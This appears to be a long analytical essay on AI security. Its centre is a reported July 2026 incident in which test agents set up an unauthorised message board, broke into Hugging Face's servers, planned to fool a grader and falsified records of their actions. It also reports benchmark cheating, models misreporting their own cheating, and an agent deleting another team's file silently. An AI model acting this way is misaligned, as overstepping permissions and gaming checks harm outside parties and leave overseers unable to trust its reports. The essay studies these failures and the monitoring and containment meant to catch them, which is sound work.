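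An institution's name is little help in telling which meaning it works on. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute has since sponsored the competition on prompt injection, which falls under the first meaning, and built simulated networks to measure how well models hack, which falls under the second.

Confusion over what "AI security" means could distort priorities. A minister who promises money for it may be thinking of a data centre that Chinese spies can't enter, while a hospital that has just bought an AI assistant needs to know what happens when the assistant reads a malicious e-mail. Even perfect protection against theft of the model's weights wouldn't help the hospital with that. Specialists in securing AI systems therefore have reason to worry that protecting a few laboratories will take money and attention away from their work.

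Harriet Farlow has long argued for more attention to AI in everyday use. She founded the Australian company Mileva Security Labs after serving as acting technical director at the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency. She told Pandagle (*Society, Sacrifice, and Realistic Attack Scenarios*, 2026) that speaking about AI security at cybersecurity conferences in 2021 felt like "shouting into a void". Intelligence agencies assumed that adversaries would exploit AI, and she was unsettled that civilian organisations were so far behind even as they rushed to deploy powerful systems.

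Farlow's view of where the field belongs has become bolder. *The Case for Including AI Security in the 2030 Cyber Security Strategy*, which she and Banfield submitted to the Australian government's consultation on its 2023–2030 cybersecurity strategy, called AI security an extension of cybersecurity. By December 2025 she was predicting that cybersecurity would soon be a subset of AI security, according to *Harriet Farlow*, Black Hat MEA's account of her talk at the conference. She also argued that security professionals should worry more about AI security than about AI safety.

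The talk drew on 91 AI security incidents that her team found in public databases. These incidents show that the attacks happen outside laboratories, but there are far fewer of them than ordinary breaches, even if many go unreported. For her prediction to come true, AI would have to become part of nearly every system that cybersecurity workers protect. That may happen, but those workers would still have to deal with ordinary problems such as stolen passwords.

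### Guarding the weights

Sella Nevo of RAND, an American research organisation, explains in the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* that stealing a model's weights removes most other defences at once. A company can monitor customers who use its model over the internet, but it can't monitor someone running a stolen copy, who can also train away the guardrails. Preventing misuse through monitoring and guardrails therefore depends on keeping the weights from being stolen.

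In a 2024 RAND report on how to protect model weights, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues analyse possible attackers and define a series of security levels. The highest, Security Level 5, should stop most top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a 2025 essay, predicts that AI companies will develop models that need this level of protection before the companies can provide it.

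A task force of about 40 people from across the industry took up the problem. One of its leaders said in a May 2025 talk, *Security* (2025), that it aimed to give American AI companies the option of reaching Level 5 within three years. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) argues for starting with the models that companies use internally. It says the time from discovering a software flaw to confirming a working exploit has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours, and warns that a stolen model could speed up attacks further.

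Companies may not secure their models well enough unprompted. Miles Brundage argues in *Why Security Comes First* that if someone steals a company's model and uses it to harm others, the company suffers only part of the damage, but it falls behind competitors while it improves its security. A former member of Anthropic's security team also discusses this incentive problem in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*.

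Others doubt that protection is possible. Alec Muffett, a security engineer, describes RAND's recommendations as great policy for information security in general but "utterly useless in the real world" for frontier weights. He compares the weights to Unix, an operating system that was once revered and later became a commodity. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, is sympathetic to the pessimists, since a state can spend enormous sums on one operation and needs to succeed only once, but still thinks weights are worth trying to protect. Weights are easier to guard than ideas because an employee can memorize a clever training method but not a thousand gigabytes of numbers.

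Muffett's comparison with Unix raises a harder problem, because a secret loses its value once something equivalent is freely available. Rescorla puts the best Chinese models, which include the best open-weight ones, roughly six months to a year behind the leading American models, and closer on some tasks. If that gap persists, guarding a model's weights keeps its abilities from becoming widely available for about a year at most. That year could be very useful to defenders who can use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers get anything as good, but much less useful to a hospital that still hasn't installed last year's patches.

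## Why offensive AI practitioners want machines that attack

Having a better model than attackers for a year helps defenders only if they use the time to find flaws in their own systems. Offensive AI practitioners think finding those flaws requires machines that attack. A machine that only reads code can list possible flaws, but one that attacks can show which of them would let an intruder in.

### Who attacks, and with whose permission

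Penetration testers work under a contract that sets out which of a client's systems they may test. Vulnerability researchers search software for unknown flaws, often in a copy on their own machine, and exploit developers turn those flaws into working attacks. Academics build attacking agents and try them on simulated networks. Government operators break into foreign networks without the targets' consent, to spy or cause damage.

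Criminals use many of the same tools without permission, which is why some AI companies vet security workers before giving them models with fewer refusals. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) sorts hostile attackers into states, criminals, terrorists, hacktivists, thrill seekers and insiders, and writes that only states can claim their attacks are legitimate. He adds that criminal groups sometimes include moonlighting state hackers, so the same person may attack both with and without a government's authority.

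The argument that offensive AI is protective suits testers better than government operators. A tester reports a flaw so that the client can fix it, but an operator who uses the same flaw to read a rival's e-mail would prefer it to stay unfixed.

### From contest machines to general-purpose models

In August 2016 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. Seven machines received previously unseen programs. Each had to find the flaws, repair its own copies and attack its rivals' copies, all without human help. The winner, Mayhem, came from a company founded by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. Mayhem then competed against human teams in the hacking contest at the DEF CON conference and finished last.

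Machines of Mayhem's generation mostly combined fuzzing, which feeds a program altered inputs until one makes it crash, with symbolic execution, which works out mathematically what input would reach a particular line of code. Mayhem did not use a language model. The machines had an easier job than human hackers, because the contest's programs ran on a simplified operating system that DARPA built for the event.

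DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, let teams add language models to their systems and tested those systems on real open-source software with planted flaws. The finalists' systems found 54 of the planted flaws and fixed 43, as well as finding 18 that nobody had planted. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. The systems no longer attacked one another, but they still scored points for producing an input that triggered a flaw, which is often the first step towards an exploit.

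General-purpose models then improved quickly at that step. In the CyberGym benchmark, a model gets a whole software project and must produce an input that triggers a vulnerability. In February 2026, *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* listed 28.9% as the best score. By October the best models scored above 85%, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

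### The case for attacking agents

The February paper makes the fullest case for agents that attack, mainly on economic grounds. Building a sophisticated exploit used to take an expert weeks or months, so attackers either concentrated on a few valuable targets or used crude automated tools on thousands. Small organisations with unusual software were fairly safe from tailored attacks because they weren't worth an expert's time.

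An attack is profitable on average when *p* · *v* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, *v* is the value of a success to the attacker, and *c* is the cost of an attempt. Suppose a dental practice would pay a ransom of $5,000. An expert whose time costs $10,000 would lose money even if the attack were certain to work. But if an agent costs $20 per attempt and succeeds once in a hundred attempts, each attempt brings in $50 on average, for a profit of $30. Attacking 10,000 such practices would then make an average profit of $300,000, even though about 9,900 of the attacks would fail.

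The paper therefore argues that agents can be dangerous without being expert hackers. Agents may also earn more from each successful attack. Ransomware gangs have usually treated all victims alike because studying each one took too long, but an agent can read a victim's files and work out what would hurt most. This calculation leaves out some costs that may not fall as fast, such as those of negotiating with victims and laundering the money.

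Human testers can't check 10,000 dental practices either, so the paper concludes that defenders need attacking agents too. It argues that guardrails are unlikely to solve the problem, since criminals can remove them from open-weight models. Ordinary vulnerability detection tools look for flaws in code but are poor at predicting how an attack would unfold. An attacking agent can try to combine several small flaws and show which ones matter.

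The economics favour the defender less than this suggests. A criminal with 10,000 targets can ignore 9,900 failures, but each dentist needs a reliable answer about one network. An agent that gets in once in a hundred attempts would nearly always report that the dentist's network was secure. Defenders can make up for some of this because they have the source code and can run the agent as often as they like. A software maker can also test a product once on behalf of every customer, though the dentist still has to install the update.

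One of the paper's three proposals is to build benchmarks that cover whole attacks, including steps that existing benchmarks leave out, such as chaining exploits together. Another is to train agents through practice. Most attacking agents at the time followed a sequence of steps that people had written, and did not improve with experience. Simulated networks suit reinforcement learning because an exploit either works or doesn't, so the reward is easy to measure.

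Finally, the paper recommends that developers keep the strongest attacking agents inside isolated, closely logged test networks, and use the findings to train other agents that only detect and repair flaws. Developers could then release the defensive agents to everyone. This plan relies heavily on containment. Five months after the paper appeared, OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's servers, so developers cannot safely assume that a test network will hold a capable attacker.

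The paper argues that criminals will use agents even if the agents are unreliable and easy to notice. It compares them to phishing kits, which were also unreliable at first but which criminals adopted because they were cheap. In November the NCSC reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks, which largely settles this point in the paper's favour. But the argument is about criminals who want money from many victims, and it gives much less reason to think that offensive agents would protect a defence ministry from a patient foreign intelligence service.

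### What decides the balance

Whether attacking agents help defenders more than attackers is a question about the offence-defence balance, an idea from international relations. Lohn traces the idea to Robert Jervis, who proposed it in 1978 as a way to judge how likely conflict is. If a technology helps defence more than offence, both sides have less to gain from attacking. On land, the rule of thumb is that an invader needs three times as many soldiers as the defender. Scholars have disagreed for decades about whether computer networks favour the attacker, as many people believe.

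Lohn doubts that anyone can usefully define a single balance between attack and defence, because the term can refer to spending, damage, the risk of war or the inconvenience of remembering thirty passwords. He collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. One argument for attackers is that they need to succeed only once, and one for defenders is that attackers must get through every defence. Both can be true of the same network, because an intruder needs only one way in but may then have to get past several alarms. Lohn expects AI to strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others.

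The balance between attackers and defenders of software depends largely on how hard a flaw is to find, how long it takes to fix, and how easily an attacker can reach it. Making flaws easier to find helps both sides at first. It could favour defenders in the long run, because they can search a program before releasing it, and a flaw they remove is gone for every attacker. Defenders gain this advantage only if programmers add flaws more slowly than machines find them.

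Slow repairs can cancel that advantage. Suppose attackers and defenders learn of a flaw on the same day, and the maker and its customers need 90 days to write and install a patch. If attackers need nine months to build an exploit, they finish too late. If they need ten hours, they have nearly the whole 90 days to use it. Cutting the ten hours to five would give them only five more hours, while halving the repair time would remove 45 days of exposure. Once exploits are quick to write, defenders therefore gain much more from faster repairs than they lose from still faster exploits.

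AI can write patches, but patching is harder than attacking in one respect: an exploit has to work only once, while a patch has to close every route to the flaw and leave the program working for everybody. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious vulnerabilities, and few of either model's patches succeeded completely. The models often closed only some of the routes, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. The researchers chose difficult flaws, and both developers have since released stronger models, so the result may understate what AI can do now. Still, it suggests that attackers and defenders won't gain equally from the same model.

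Established cybersecurity controls mostly determine how easily an attacker can reach a flaw, and they can help even when nobody knows the flaw exists.

### Flaws found

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, is the largest public test so far of what defenders can do with a model that is good at finding flaws. It gives organisations responsible for critical software access to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most capable family of models for hacking. The partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were rated critical or high severity.

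In a statement quoted in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), Anthropic says the figure comes from a survey of only some partners and that it expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate may be too high, since partners who found a lot may have been more likely to answer. Outsiders also can't check the partners' counts. Schneier (2026) had already complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details.

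Outsiders can check more of Anthropic's open-source work, because the company publishes a dashboard of totals and a ledger that lists each flaw it has reported or plans to report. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly patch in their own products. It therefore can't confirm or refute the figure of 129,000.

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
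|---|---|---|
| At least 129,000 | Flaws that Glasswing partners verified, April to July 2026 | Partners outside the survey |
| 37,966 | Crashes and suspected flaws that Claude models found in open-source software by 2 November | Any check that they are real |
| 5,087 | Reports that Anthropic or its contractors sent to open-source maintainers | Confirmed flaws still waiting for a report |
| 629 | Reported flaws for which maintainers have released a patch | Whether users installed it |
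| 217 | Ledger entries marked as fixed | Patched flaws whose entries have another status |
| Over 100,000 | Flaws in all software that entered public records in 2026 by mid-November | Flaws that companies fixed without publishing them |

### Flaws fixed

The figure of 217 comes from Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he calls the result "a staggering failure". According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Garrity also counted another 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed. The rest of the ledger consists of duplicates, withdrawn entries and 193 flaws that Anthropic had not yet reported.

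Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) gives a much higher number of fixes for the same date, 629. It counts every reported flaw that maintainers have since patched, even if they never replied to the report. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches and hides most details of a flaw until its disclosure window closes, which may explain part of the gap. Garrity had found a similar mismatch in September, 202 against 421. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) wondered whether an AI had helped compile the ledger without enough human review.

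The ledger lists only 15 new fixes between September and November, which would mean repairs had almost stopped, but the dashboard lists 208. A mailing-list message hosted by Openwall (2026) records the dashboard's figures for 22 May, when maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%. By November they had patched 629 of 5,087, or 12%. Maintainers are therefore fixing a growing share, but about seven in eight reported flaws still have no patch.

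Garrity's comparison of 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings is harsher than the evidence supports. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these findings as every distinct crash or hypothesis Claude produced, before anyone checked it. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% as real. Maintainers can't repair flaws nobody has reported to them, so it is fairer to compare fixes with the number of flaws reported.

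He is right, though, that checking and repair have not kept up with discovery. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by that route because capacity was limited. Anthropic sent another 3,225 reports directly, without the independent check. This saves Anthropic time but leaves the checking to maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. The curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, had to read 34 such reports and judged that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. One project's results don't establish the error rate for the other reports.

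Delay also gives other people time to find the same flaw. By September the ledger contained 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them. The delay caused no known harm in those cases, but an attacker could also have found the flaws independently. In October, Anthropic (2026) announced a wider programme to help defenders and conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

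### Flaws exploited

Public vulnerability records, which cover far more than Anthropic's work, gained more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Glasswing's partners verified more flaws in four months than everyone recorded in those ten-plus months. The public count can be lower because a flaw gets a CVE, the standard public identifier, only if somebody publishes it, and a company that repairs its own internal systems often has no reason to do so.

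Clubic also reported that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and that this share has stayed steady. If the share stays the same while the total doubles from 50,000 to 100,000, the number of exploited flaws also doubles, from roughly 700 to 1,400. In August, however, Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of exploited flaws was not growing from year to year. The difference may be because he was discussing the first half of 2026, before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC dates to September. Both measures leave out attacks that nobody has noticed.

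Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs he could credit to Anthropic. At a rate of 1.4%, he would have found about six. He offers this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. But the count could also be low because Glasswing did what it was supposed to do, which was to have defenders find and patch flaws before attackers could exploit them.

If attackers use only a small fraction of flaws, a maintainer with hundreds of reports mainly needs to know which to fix first. That need may be the best argument for agents that attack in late 2026, when finding flaws is no longer the difficult part. By trying to break in, an agent can show that a flaw is reachable and useful to an intruder, which a severity label alone cannot show. The labels in Anthropic's ledger were a poor guide. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical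 or high, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings.

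## Whether the Hugging Face incident was a failure of alignment or of containment

When the agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI was testing their offensive skill on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must produce a working exploit for software with a known vulnerability. The agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a "flag", data that it should be able to reach only by breaking in. No human told the agents to attack Hugging Face. AI safety researchers mostly blame the agents' aims, while cybersecurity practitioners mostly blame OpenAI's precautions.

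### From a message board to a break-in

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began two months earlier, in May, when agents in training that should have worked alone started leaving one another messages on an unauthorised message board. Some also reached the internet. One team at OpenAI noticed both problems in late May, but when agents caused an outage on 4 July, the people leading the response did not know about the board or what it meant. They closed one security hole and rebuilt the affected service. The rebuild happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed.

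On 8 July the agents started a new board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The agents got into the company's servers the next day. About 700 took part in the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

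When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly three days later, it did not know whose model was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. The company's investigators used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, after the guardrails on commercial models blocked their first attempt. The company rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

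OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that two of its models, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, were behind the attack. OpenAI had reduced both models' tendency to refuse hacking requests so that the test would measure their full ability. METR attributes about 95% of the agents to the research model.

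OpenAI later added that the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data, and that GPT-5.6 Sol agents had copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. The breach did fairly little damage, but Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, called it a turning point because it was the first known cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and carried out.

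Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had reached the internet during internal tests and hacked outside companies' servers, according to Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026). In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents in its tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models had created fake online personas and acted against "real people and organizations", according to Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026). In September Google announced that Gemini models had hacked three companies' systems in May, according to the incident list in Millar's *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (2026).

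### What the agents were after

OpenAI's first explanation was that the agents broke in to steal the answers to their test. METR's explanation centers on impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the vulnerability the task specifies, which means that many agents were given a task they couldn't complete. OpenAI's figures show that this mattered. Before the incident, 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These tasks were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

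The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag without exploiting anything. But they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that an automated grader would read a record of their actions and reject any flag they had obtained the wrong way, so they looked for ways to fool the grader. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the grader worked. Some agents also learned to falsify the record of their actions. METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, and all of it appeared to be small-scale testing.

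OpenAI's version of the test did not have this grader. The agents could have received full marks for the flags they already had, so the attack gained them nothing. This makes such behaviour hard to predict from the rewards on offer, because a developer who examined the real scoring rules would have found no reason for the agents to attack Hugging Face.

METR's account has limits, most of which METR acknowledges. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI working with over a thousand transcripts, many of them too long for anyone to read in full. They left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. The scope, which OpenAI agreed to, also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and how the behaviour had developed in training. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the account of motives,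 which depends more on the model's summaries.

"Motive" is a loose word here. In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Moody (2026) objects that calling agents rogue treats software like a person and obscures the real issues. Investigators can tell what the agents were working towards from their written reasoning and their actions, whether or not the agents wanted anything in the human sense.

### The rival readings

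Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that the AI safety community has largely seen the Hugging Face incident as a crisis for alignment, while security practitioners have largely seen it as the result of companies skipping basic precautions. The two communities mostly accept the same facts.

| What happened | Read as a failure of alignment | Read as a failure of containment |
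|---|---|---|
| Agents wrote that the attack was out of scope, and most joined anyway | They put the score above their instructions | OpenAI had no monitor reading what they wrote |
| Many tasks were impossible | The agents would not give up | OpenAI let agents run for days on broken tasks |
| Agents had used message boards since May | Training had taught them to | Staff saw the signs and did not stop the runs |
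| OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses for customers | The model's own values did not hold it back | OpenAI should have replaced them with others |

Neither community was unanimous. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Hamiel urged his fellow security practitioners to calm down (*Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident*, 2026), which suggests that many of them were alarmed too.

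### Evidence that the agents' aims were at fault

One objection to the alignment reading is that the agents did roughly what OpenAI asked, since it told them to hack and made them less likely to refuse. *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) similarly argues that the agents were not cheating or hacking, because OpenAI had not properly restricted them and they followed a logical path to an outside server.

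He is right about the restrictions, but METR's evidence contradicts the rest. The agents had instructions to use only the specified vulnerability, with a warning that any other approach would fail. Agents discussed this rule at length while looking for ways around it. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then added "Yet goal solution". Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a third posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. The hesitant agent took this as authorisation, although no human had given any.

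A few agents did refuse. One described the attack as "clearly unethical" and left the board, and others objected to particular tactics, such as e-mailing a dataset's owner to ask for access. These refusals suggest that the models could recognise the boundary. They did so fairly often, but it seldom changed what they did, especially when other agents were asking for help.

The best evidence that the incident was a failure of alignment comes from before the test. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code and probed the limits of their tools. The training then reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised communication between agents also became more common during the run. If this is correct, the model already had habits that OpenAI had accidentally rewarded when the July test began,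 much as Hubinger would expect. But this evidence rests on OpenAI's word, because METR did not examine the training.

### Evidence that the precautions were at fault

Practitioners can point to OpenAI's own admission that it did not monitor chains of thought in these evaluations, though it already did so in much of its other work. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the guardrails on the company's public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. METR also thought the filters OpenAI had switched off would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions.

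Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, which also reflects badly on OpenAI. OpenAI knew it was running tens of thousands of agents with hacking skills and reduced refusals, and it had access to their reasoning, while Hugging Face had only the traces the agents left on its machines.

The claim about the monitors deserves some scepticism, though. It concerns the system OpenAI had in August, not the one it had in July, and OpenAI says it used what it learned from its investigation to improve how well its monitors catch this kind of behaviour. A detector usually does well on the case its designers have just studied. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. People at OpenAI had seen agents using a message board in late May, six weeks before the attack, but the information did not reach those who needed it, and a monitor's warning might not have reached them either.

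One of OpenAI's experiments is hard to classify as being about either alignment or containment. OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym, and the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software it has in ChatGPT. The weights were the same, so OpenAI had not retrained the model to have better aims. But instructions are not a barrier either, since they work only if the model follows them.

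### Why both causes can be real

The attack was possible only because the agents would not stop and the restrictions on them failed. If the agents had abandoned their impossible tasks, the weaknesses in OpenAI's network would have gone unused that week. The agents would still have spent a few days plotting against a nonexistent grader if the network had held, but hardly anyone outside OpenAI would have heard about it.

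A simple calculation shows how the two causes combine. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 agents, and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. If the agents are isolated from one another, two get out on average. If they share a message board, the first one out can tell all the others how it escaped. In July, a single agent found the credentials that the rest then used.

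Better alignment lowers each agent's chance of trying to escape and succeeding. If that chance falls a hundredfold, to one in a million, the probability of any escape in one test drops to about 2%. But a developer that runs 50 such tests still has about a 63% chance of at least one escape. Better containment can also lower each agent's chance of escaping, and it limits what happens after one gets out by keeping agents apart. A developer that runs agents on this scale will probably need both.

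Anthropic, Google and a government institute that specialises in testing dangerous models also had incidents, which is consistent with this account and makes it harder to blame everything on carelessness at OpenAI. But all four organisations may have guarded their internal tests too lightly, since AI developers have long treated such tests as less risky than public releases.

### Kapoor and Narayanan's middle position

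Kapoor and Narayanan are computer scientists known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology", whose effects people can manage much as they managed those of earlier inventions. In their essay of 14 September, they agree with the security practitioners on the main point, that the incidents were primarily a security problem. They believe known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

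They disagree with the practitioners about whether this makes the problem easy. They think securing capable agents, which they call AI control, takes more than applying 30-year-old security methods to something new. Methods that would have worked in July may not work on later models, so companies may need to invest in better ones. OpenAI's experience supports this view, because the company had tested its isolated environment before the agents got out of it.

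They agree with safety researchers that technical measures and new policy are urgently needed. But they expect extra money to do more good in control than in alignment. They also reject the assumption that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic, and would rather build defences against particular dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Their proposals include research on control, tools that make existing methods easier to use, and changes within companies to ensure that staff use them. They also want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do.

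Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to dangers that arise before a model's release, and underestimated how quickly models could improve at hacking. They think they correctly predicted that signs of trouble would appear while agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done.

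The July incident mostly supports this. The agents tried to falsify records of their actions but wrote their plans openly in their chains of thought, apparently because they did not expect the grader to look there. This is reassuring about the models of 2026, but less so about later ones if, as Lindsey reported, models are getting better at solving problems without written reasoning. If that continues, a developer could use every method that would have worked in July and still miss the next incident.

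Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that AI companies quickly tightened security after the summer's break-ins, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what models can do. The case for preferring control to alignment depends on closing that gap.

### How much models differ

If the incident were purely a matter of weak barriers, different models should behave about equally badly behind the same barriers. They don't.

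The UK's AI Security Institute tested how often models cheat on hacking tasks by taking banned shortcuts or going outside the task's scope, and found that every model tried to. Over 475 runs each, the rate was 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 14.1% for the older GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The Decoder quotes the institute's conclusion that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, including its alignment training, "and not just raw capability".

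Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The AI Security Institute found that models did not consistently admit to cheating, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules.

Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but does not stop it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest instructions listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. They cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's infrastructure, which is closer to what OpenAI's agents did in July.

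The widest differences come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026. It measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Gray Swan listed within a week of each other in November, had rates of 8.0% and 18.6%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

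The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest on the same scenarios, so most of the difference must come from the models and how their developers trained them. This is good evidence for the safety researchers' view that a model's own tendencies matter. It is also encouraging that a very capable model can have a low rate of cheating.

A low rate on this test does not mean that a model would have behaved well in July. Gray Swan's tasks are ordinary ones, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly had impossible tasks and days to work on them. The lowest rates may also rest on very few events. Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, so if each scenario had two variants, there would be 250 runs per model, and 0.8% would be two runs. Even 0.8% of 20,000 agents is 160 agents. A company with a few assistants could reasonably choose the model that cheats least and accept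 the remaining risk, but a developer testing tens of thousands of agents at once can't rely on that choice to keep them all from cheating.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI responded as though both readings were correct. On the containment side, it deactivated and encrypted the research model, began isolating agents more strictly from one another and from the internet, and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It now requires monitoring of the chain of thought whenever it trains or evaluates models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI also clarified who can stop a run and who can approve its restart, which addresses the failure to act on the signs in May.

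On the alignment side, it expanded the use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also training models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them, and to stay within their permissions on long tasks even when they find exposed credentials. These measures directly address what went wrong in July. *Teaching Claude Why* gives some reason for caution, since training Claude on situations close to a test improved its score on that test but not its behaviour elsewhere.

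GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate of cheating in December is what one would expect if this training worked, but Gray Swan's figures can't show that it did. They also aren't directly comparable with the AI Security Institute's 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the tasks are different. OpenAI changed its training and its security at about the same time, so even a long period without incidents wouldn't show which change helped more.

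### Observations that would shift the balance

The strongest evidence for the alignment reading would be a repeat of the incident under strong containment. If agents broke out of a system with no route to the internet, no means of reaching one another and a working monitor, nobody could blame a lack of basic precautions. Practitioners might still find a mistake in hindsight, as investigators nearly always do after a breach, but it would support the containment reading only if a competent team could have been expected to avoid it.

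If developers ran many large tests on models that still cheat often and none escaped, that would favour the containment reading, because it would show that a developer can safely run a badly behaved model if it takes enough care. Escapes that stopped only when cheating rates fell would favour the alignment reading.

OpenAI could run a cleaner experiment with the test it already has for measuring how often models compromise infrastructure. It could run the July models and their successors through the test in a sealed copy of the old, weaker environment, with imitation outside services. If the successors gave up on impossible tasks where the July models attacked, the improvement would have to come from the models, since the environment would be the same. The result would be more convincing if the tasks were unlike those in the new training and researchers could show that the models did not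 recognise the test.

Kapoor and Narayanan's position would be harder to defend if investigators found a serious incident in which the monitor was running and staff were ready to respond, but the agents' written reasoning showed no sign of misbehaviour. It would be stronger if monitors kept catching kinds of misbehaviour their designers had not studied, especially in models that reason less in writing.

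## Should AI models refuse to help with attacks

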